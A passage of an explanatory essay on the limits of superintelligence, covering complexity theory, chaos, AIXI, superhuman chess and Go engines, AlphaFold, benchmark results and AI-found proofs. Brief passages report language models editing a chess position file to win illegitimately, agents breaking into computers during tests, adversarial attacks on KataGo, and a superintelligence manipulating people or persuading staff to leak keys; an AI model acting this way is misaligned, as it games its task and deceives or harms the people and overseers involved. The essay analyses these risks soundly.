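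The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. If each trial erases one bit, a 20-watt computer at the Landauer limit would try every combination of 100 variables in about six years, but 120 variables would take six million years. The full three-millionfold improvement that remains in chips would add only about 21 variables to the number the computer could handle in a given time. Even if all 24 orders of magnitude were raw speed, they would add only about 80.

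Encryption relies on similar arithmetic. A common type uses a 256-bit key, so an attacker who guesses has 2²⁵⁶ keys to try. Even if each guess used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, trying every key would take the sun's entire output for about two trillion times the present age of the universe. No ordinary computer will ever search those keys one by one, however intelligent its designer. But a superintelligence might avoid the search by finding a flaw in the encryption program or persuading an employee to hand over the key.

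It also doesn't cover cleverer methods of solving the problem. Nobody has proved that 3-SAT needs anything like 2ⁿ steps. The P versus NP question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the question is still open. For now, they derive limits from conjectures such as the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

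In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. The new algorithms take about 2 to the power of C·n log log n / √(log n) steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, this exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, though extremely slowly, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. With logarithms to base 2 and C = 1, which is far too generous to the algorithms, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

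*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two specialists in the field, called the hypothesis "toast", although its author had not checked the proof himself. OpenAI had also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, an MIT researcher who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

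The result matters a lot to theorists but so far has almost no practical use for solving 3-SAT problems. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. In the most favourable case, after his own improvements, it must have about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. He also gives a proof that a class of similar algorithms can't beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The paper is a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, so others still need to check these figures. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that the result poses no security threat now, but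 that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

Theorists had used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of other limits. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these survive almost unchanged when based on a weaker conjecture from 1990. Under that conjecture, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this. For the shortest tour through n points on a plane, the original hypothesis ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 conjecture rules out an exponent of n^0.49, which is almost as strong. The 1990 conjecture is also unproven, and the paper discusses which weaker conjectures could replace it if it proved false too.

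AI may also prove that certain limits exist. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a claimed proof about the permanent, a quantity that looks almost the same as the determinant of a grid of numbers but is much harder to compute. According to the proof, no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid (like n² or n³). The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked it. If the proof is correct, this limit can't be overturned, whereas the exponential time hypothesis is unproven and could turn out to be false.

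Even a proved limit of this sort usually concerns the worst case. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is hard in this technical sense even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of real proteins well. Evolution presumably favoured proteins that fold reliably, and those are not the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than worst-case bounds suggest. A hospital, for example, only needs a method that works on the molecules in its patients.

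### Questions that no program can answer

Some problems can't be solved by any program, however much time it has. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Kurt Gödel had already proved a related result, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable.

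No amount of speed or intelligence can overcome these limits, but they are narrow. Turing's proof rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will halt, but people settle the question for particular programs every day, often by writing them so that the answer is easy to work out. The proof also applies to people who want to check an AI. They can't have a general test for whether a program will ever do something harmful, but they could still try to build a system whose behaviour they can prove things about.

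### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even unlimited intelligence would not produce the foresight that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, because many physical systems are chaotic. Laplace described an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe, for which "nothing would be uncertain". If Heninger and Johnson are right, chaos would limit a superintelligence even in long-range prediction, where its advantage looks unusually large.

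In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. If the error doubles every period T, an initial error e becomes e × 2^(t/T) after time t. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens at

t = T × log₂(E/e)

Making the initial error a million times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20T, because log₂(1,000,000) is about 20. Making it a billion times smaller extends the forecast by about 30T. The arithmetic is the same as for 3-SAT, except that the gain is in periods of foresight rather than variables.

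Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how small the initial error can be, because it rules out perfectly precise measurement. An uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to a metre in 33 doublings. If a machine part were chaotic and its error doubled every second, no intelligence could predict its position more than about half a minute ahead.

According to Heninger and Johnson, weather forecasts become less accurate than local historical averages after about ten days. Forecasts have improved steadily, but they suspect that this took exponentially more computing power. For the atmosphere, the formula above overestimates how far ahead we can predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A gust changes in seconds and a storm over days, so T shrinks as measurements become finer.

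Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can tell today whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The statistics of simple chaotic systems are stable, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict them better than people can. But they add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into several different patterns depending on how they start.

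Foresight also matters less to someone who can intervene. A person balancing a broom on her palm can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but she can keep it upright by watching it and moving her hand. If she corrects the error once every period T, it only doubles between corrections. A machine that can measure and act often enough can keep an unstable system in a chosen state without predicting far ahead. The limit on prediction therefore applies most strongly to things that a superintelligence can't influence or has to get right the first time.

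### Predicting and manipulating people

Heninger and Johnson report evidence that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. No one knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term, because it couldn't predict how she would respond to everything it showed her.

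This is a reasonable argument against the idea of a machine that plans somebody's life years ahead, move by move. It is much weaker against ordinary manipulation, which can work even if chaos in the brain rules out long-range prediction. A con artist says something, watches the reaction and adjusts, much like the person with the broom, so he doesn't need to predict the whole conversation. Someone who sends a fraudulent message to a million people gets a thousand victims if one in a thousand falls for it, without knowing beforehand who they will be.

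Chaos could have more effect on whole brain emulation, Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence. An emulation has to replace each neuron with a simpler model. If neurons are chaotic in the more complicated ways, no simple model may be good enough, and the emulation might have to simulate proteins or even atoms. Heninger and Johnson think this could make emulation on an ordinary computer far more difficult, or impossible. The objection is strongest if the emulation has to make the same choices as the original person. A good weather model can produce realistic storms that never happen, and an emulation that only had to think as well as the original person could likewise differ from her in detail.

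### The best possible agent

So far the limits have concerned particular tasks or resources. The Legg-Hutter score covers all computable tasks at once. In symbols, it is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

where V(μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ.

AIXI, the ideal agent that tops this score, weights its hypotheses about the world in the same way. Suppose it has observed 10101010. One program that fits is "repeat 10 forever". A longer program, "repeat 10 four times, then print zeros", also fits. If it is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first program's weight. After each observation, AIXI reweights all such hypotheses, works out which plan has the highest expected reward across them, takes that plan's first step and starts again. It needs no separate instruction to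 explore, because a plan's expected reward already includes any later reward from what AIXI would learn by following it.

AIXI is incomputable because it depends on the output of every program, including programs that never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Brute-force approximations need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains.

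Because the score is an average, AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. The weights also depend partly on the programming language used to define K. If describing an environment takes 100 more bits in one language than in another, the environment's weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller in the first language. Theorists often ignore this because the difference in length has a fixed maximum for any two languages, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice.

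AIXI also can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of its surroundings, because it is not computable and considers only computable worlds. This is a serious gap in the original theory for a superintelligence that shares the world with copies and rivals. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues with a 2025 extension that addresses it.

The theory does set a limit on learning from data. No method of prediction makes fewer mistakes than AIXI's when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, so even an ideal mind has to observe some things before it can know them. But real systems are nowhere near that limit, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to stop near the human level. Genewein and colleagues note that training a large model to predict text resembles the predicting part of AIXI. They take this as some support for the view that present methods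 could reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

### From general limits to particular feats

Genewein and colleagues collect most of these limits in a table, along with several practical ones: experiments take time, building things uses energy, and no instrument measures perfectly. They also note that some arrangements of matter may be logically possible but impossible to produce with a finite amount of space and energy.

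The limits set by physics, mathematics and unpredictability don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The Landauer limit permits far more computation than biologists have ever used, and a signal travelling at the speed of light crosses the body in a few billionths of a second. Complexity theory would matter if a cure required the exact solution of a huge worst-case problem, but nobody has shown that it does. Chaos may make it impossible to predict what one cell will do next year, but a doctor could measure and correct, and might need only the statistics. Physics permits healthy young bodies, since they exist. Whether a treatment could turn an old body into something like a young one, and keep it that way, depends on biology.

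The answer on ageing could still be no, for a reason biologists haven't discovered yet. Genewein and colleagues are also cautious about simulating a full human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate, and the known limits don't easily settle whether those are possible either.

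## Machines already far above people in one field

Physics and mathematics allow for abilities far above human level, but they don't show what happens when a machine has them. Machines already have such abilities in a few fields. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have since become far stronger than any person at both chess and Go. These narrow systems are the closest available test of what superintelligence might be like.

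### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". When Vinge himself tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

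Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which uses chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. But they could predict that it would try to win, and that it would beat most people.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and assign a probability to each move it might make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but it is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because you have probably missed why the move is strong.

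Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises the objection that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pen and paper. This is possible in principle, but the person would be carrying out the machine's computation rather than anticipating its result. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

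So the argument allows that people can know something about a greater mind. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* thought that even if we were like ants to such minds, we might still draw some simple conclusions about how they would behave. But to predict the result, we need to know the machine's goal and whether its advantage is large enough to achieve it. Chess programmers know the goal because they chose it, but there may be nobody who knows the goals of a misaligned superintelligence, one pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

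### How much room there is above the best human

On the Elo scale, the difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger one's expected score per game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best chess programs, usually called engines, are rated around 3,600 on engine lists. A gap of about 720 points gives the engine an expected score of 98.4%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Over 100 games, Carlsen would score about one and a half points, or three draws and 97 losses if he never won. This estimate is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and people by playing people.

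In Go the gap looks larger. On DeepMind's scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 a year later. That difference implies that the older program should win about one game in 4,000, and it lost all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Zero. Ratings from matches between related programs can exaggerate progress against other opponents, but in 2018 the program Fine Art also beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, despite giving him a two-stone head start.

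How much stronger chess engines could still become is a separate question. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish for a 2018 paper, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That score corresponds to an Elo difference of only about 50 points.

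Nobody has solved chess, but most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player can win only when its opponent makes a mistake. A perfect player who won 10% of games against today's best engine and drew the rest would be rated only 35 Elo points higher. It therefore seems possible to play chess much better than people do, but perhaps not much better than today's engines, at least from the normal starting position.

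In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, machines can't surpass people, because people can already play it perfectly. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich", relative to some level of intelligence, if a mind at that level can't make perfect decisions in it. Chess is rich for people in this sense. Persuasion, military strategy and biology are surely closer to chess than to tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows how far the best people fall short of the best possible performance in any of them, because no far stronger player exists to compare them with.

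### How much material better play can replace

A superintelligence might start with fewer resources than the people it competed with, so it matters how far skill can make up for a disadvantage. In chess, this can be measured with odds matches, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces. Most recent odds matches involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that is modelled on AlphaZero and has versions specialised for playing at odds.

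| Missing piece | Opponent | Time per player | Engine's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Classical (hours) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |
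| Queen | Players rated above 3,000 online for one-minute chess | 1 minute | 338 | 50 | 58 |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the Lenderman result. It was a sharp change from three earlier matches at knight odds against grandmasters, in which the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs, reported the Benjamin and one-minute results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's match. Nakamura had already lost 14–2 at knight odds and drawn a very fast match at queen odds, and he was surprised to lose with an extra rook.

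The engine does much better when its opponents are short of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a knight-odds match against the grandmaster Awonder Liang. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the match's other four games. At queen odds, Kaufman says that the best players can outscore the engine if they get one extra second a move. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, he says that the streamer Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), beat the queen-odds engine 3–2 with five minutes plus three seconds a move.

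The best test at slow speeds is Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the source of the table's other rook result. There was prize money for wins and draws, and the players sat together in a club, which made cheating difficult. Leela performed at a rating of 2,321 without a rook. Nobody with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97% beat it, and some players lost with 90–92%. They rarely made obvious blunders, but Leela kept the position complicated, and their small mistakes gradually erased the advantage of the extra rook.

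Kaufman estimates from these games and others that a fair classical match would need a human rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. Many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings, in which case the engine was also stronger than its results suggest. But he is reporting on his own project, and 31 games is a small sample. The best human players are rated well above 2,600, so by his estimate they should still win a classical match at knight odds.

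Even when an engine takes a larger handicap, few players may be skilled enough to exploit it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge in which the engine started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Titled players competed for $300 and played more than 400 games at the speed used most often, three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average.

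### Playing the opponent rather than the board

Looking further ahead made the engines worse at odds chess, so it doesn't explain how they became this good. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When the engine starts without its queen, a deep search shows that every move loses, so it picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. Kaufman (2025) said later in the same thread that the knight-odds engine therefore stopped searching after about a second, and that his tests showed more time would have made it play worse.

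Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way round this. Leela's search repeatedly follows possible lines of play, and normally spends more and more of its effort on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Joshi's method freezes the mix of opposing replies after a set number of visits. Suppose the search has by then tried a strong reply six times and a natural-looking mistake four times. Ordinary search would soon disregard the mistake, so setting a trap would look pointless. With the frozen mix, the opponent in the search keeps making the mistake 40% of the time, so the engine can calculate what the trap would gain.

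| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, win rate | Frozen replies, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

These results come from games at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Extra thinking helps once the machine has a realistic model of the mistakes its opponent makes. The grandmaster Sadler likewise writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.

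A machine's record can be a misleading bound on what it can do. Joshi notes that before 2023, even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. Anyone who treated that as the limit of what superhuman chess could do from a lost position would have been wrong within two years. The rules hadn't changed and engines had been superhuman for decades, but programmers had begun to train them for this task.

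### Learning from the machine

If superhuman knowledge is partly teachable, people might keep some understanding of what a superintelligence is doing. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero to test whether such knowledge can be taught. They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play its search preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept the ones that were missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

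Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. This suggests the concepts were learnable, but four players is a tiny sample, and with no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, which left out those that might be hardest for people to follow, so the experiment can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us.

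### Superhuman programs with weak spots

A program that is far better than people on average can still lose to some opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though a human amateur could beat the new program.

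A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacking program's games and beat a leading KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

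The weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it against repeated rounds of new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of their games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

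People can't count on a superintelligence having a similar flaw to exploit. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A system that detected it was losing and changed its approach would be much harder to beat. Still, the Go results show that superhuman performance in ordinary play does not guarantee good behaviour in unusual situations, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on such a system.

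### AlphaFold and the laboratory

Unlike games, which people invent, protein folding is a natural process. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

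This removed only one bottleneck. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and concluded in their title that the predictions "are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination". Even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experimental structures, and about a tenth of them contained substantial mistakes. AlphaFold also mainly predicts a single shape, while many proteins move between several or have parts with no fixed shape. A later version handles other molecules attached to the protein, but researchers still have to test whether a drug candidate works and whether it is toxic.

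AlphaFold also relied on laboratory work for its training. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess, because a computer can apply them exactly and play against itself as many times as needed; by Joshi's count, it trained on 44 million such games. AlphaFold had no equivalent, and learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century. In a field without such data, a similar system could not have been trained until someone collected it.

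### Sanders's forecast from chess

Ted Sanders argued in 2023 that narrow systems let us forecast what superintelligence would be like, and that the forecast is fairly reassuring. AlphaZero was so strong at chess that he would have bet his savings on it against all the world's grandmasters together. Yet it found no secret shortcut to victory. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, experts could follow most of its moves, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. Sanders expects a superintelligence designing a fusion power plant to work in much the same way, starting from known methods of confining plasma, running imperfect simulations and learning from experiments, as people do, but more efficiently.

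He also claimed that AlphaZero was superhuman only in a fair fight. Taking a pawn to be worth about 200 Elo points, he calculated that AlphaZero would drop from about 3,500 to 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. This was reasonable given how engines played at the time, but Kaufman now says that a human needs to be close to international master level, or about 2,400, to break even against the queen-odds engine in blitz. Sanders may still be right about slow games, since the same conversion would put the engine at about 2,500 without a rook, close to Kaufman's classical estimate of 2,400. His prediction failed where people had little time to think, as they would against a machine that thought much faster than they did.

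Chess may also be an unusually favourable example for his view that superhuman play looks familiar, because people had studied it intensively for centuries before computers arrived. But even in chess, according to Hindustan Times, engines have rehabilitated openings for Black that experts considered dubious or unplayable. Go changed more. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and found that, after superhuman programs appeared, the quality of play improved markedly and players began to try more new moves. If tic-tac-toe, chess and Go are ranked from simple to rich, the machine's advantage and its ability to surprise people both grow with the richness of the game, and the world is much richer than Go.

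The largest difference is that a game's rules list every action open to the program. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. No rules list every action open to a system that can write software, hire people or run a laboratory. Even in chess, the guarantee depends on what the program can access. Palisade Research found in 2025 that some general language models, told to beat a strong engine, edited the file that stored the position instead of winning by legal moves.

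Sanders's argument is stronger as a claim about how a superintelligence would have to learn. The world's rules are only partly known and no computer can run them exactly, so a machine can't master fusion or medicine by playing against itself. AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments, which fits his picture of a fusion designer that still has to build prototypes. But the finished design, or what somebody does with it, might not look familiar.

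## What tests and field data show about general AI systems

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude will attempt almost any task somebody can describe in words, whereas a chess engine only plays chess and AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules. Researchers can therefore test the same general model on mathematics, persuasion, biology and software. Scores on hard tests rose very fast in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to say whether practical effects kept up, because studying them takes months and developers replace the models in the meantime.

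### Tests with little room left

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. A wrong answer key lowers a good model's score. But if Tier 4 had the same share of errors as the whole collection, a model that solved every error-free problem would still have scored about 58% on the old set, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

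ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve every game. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's method of managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, much as the odds-chess results depended on how programmers set up the engine.

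Once a model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can't show how much better the next model is. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said its existing mathematics benchmarks had reached this point. It then gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 more problems.

### Open problems in mathematics

Similar claims have been wrong before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

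On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the new model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the theory of computation, among them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model got a publishable result on about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI decided what was worth publishing.

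Many of these results are still only claims. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. Some are hard even for experts to judge. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of the writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

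The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much better support. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes in one complex number and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from the standard estimate. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these inputs, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly one half, which would mean that the count stays as close to the estimate as possible. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

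On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

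Nobody can read 17 million lines, so confidence in the proof depends on software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. But the kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains, so people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

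The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both points within a day, in a statement reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the result. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct.

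The communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the problem and did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the company misjudged what its own model would do three months later.

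The certificate also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this claim, so it is true even if OpenAI's own argument is wrong.

Two other results, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, are less secure. In September OpenAI claimed to have shown that the equations allow a fluid pushed by an outside force to reach infinite speed. Many mathematicians find this credible, but it has no formal recognition. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the same without the outside force. When they announced it, nobody outside the team had checked the proof, which relied on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

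In mathematics, better thinking is nearly all that anyone needs, since there are no experiments to wait for and Lean can replace months of refereeing. Understanding a proof takes longer. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. His colleague Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function used many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the November proof looked completely different at first glance. The October result would fit Sanders's expectation that superhuman work will look familiar. Mathematicians can rely on the November theorem at once, but they can't build on its method until a person or another model explains it to them.

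### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect even large advances in AI to change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. The last stage can take decades, even if the first is quick. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they benefited much from them, because they first had to rearrange the factory floor. Testing and regulation add further delay where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

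Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A system that reasons very well has little power if nobody gives it money, equipment or authority. They think the important decisions are how much of these to give AI systems, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep control of systems they can't fully trust.

The usual reply is that older technologies depended on people to put them to use because they couldn't act themselves; an electric motor, for example, can't redesign a factory. An AI agent, meaning a system that sends messages and runs programs without approval for each step, might write the software a company needs to use the agent, or pay somebody to do physical work. Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers during tests, without those organisations having to adopt anything.

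Falling prices may also speed up adoption. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and another in which it fell thirteenfold. But a factory must still be rearranged to make good use of electric motors, however cheap they are, so lower prices weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only where price was what limited adoption.

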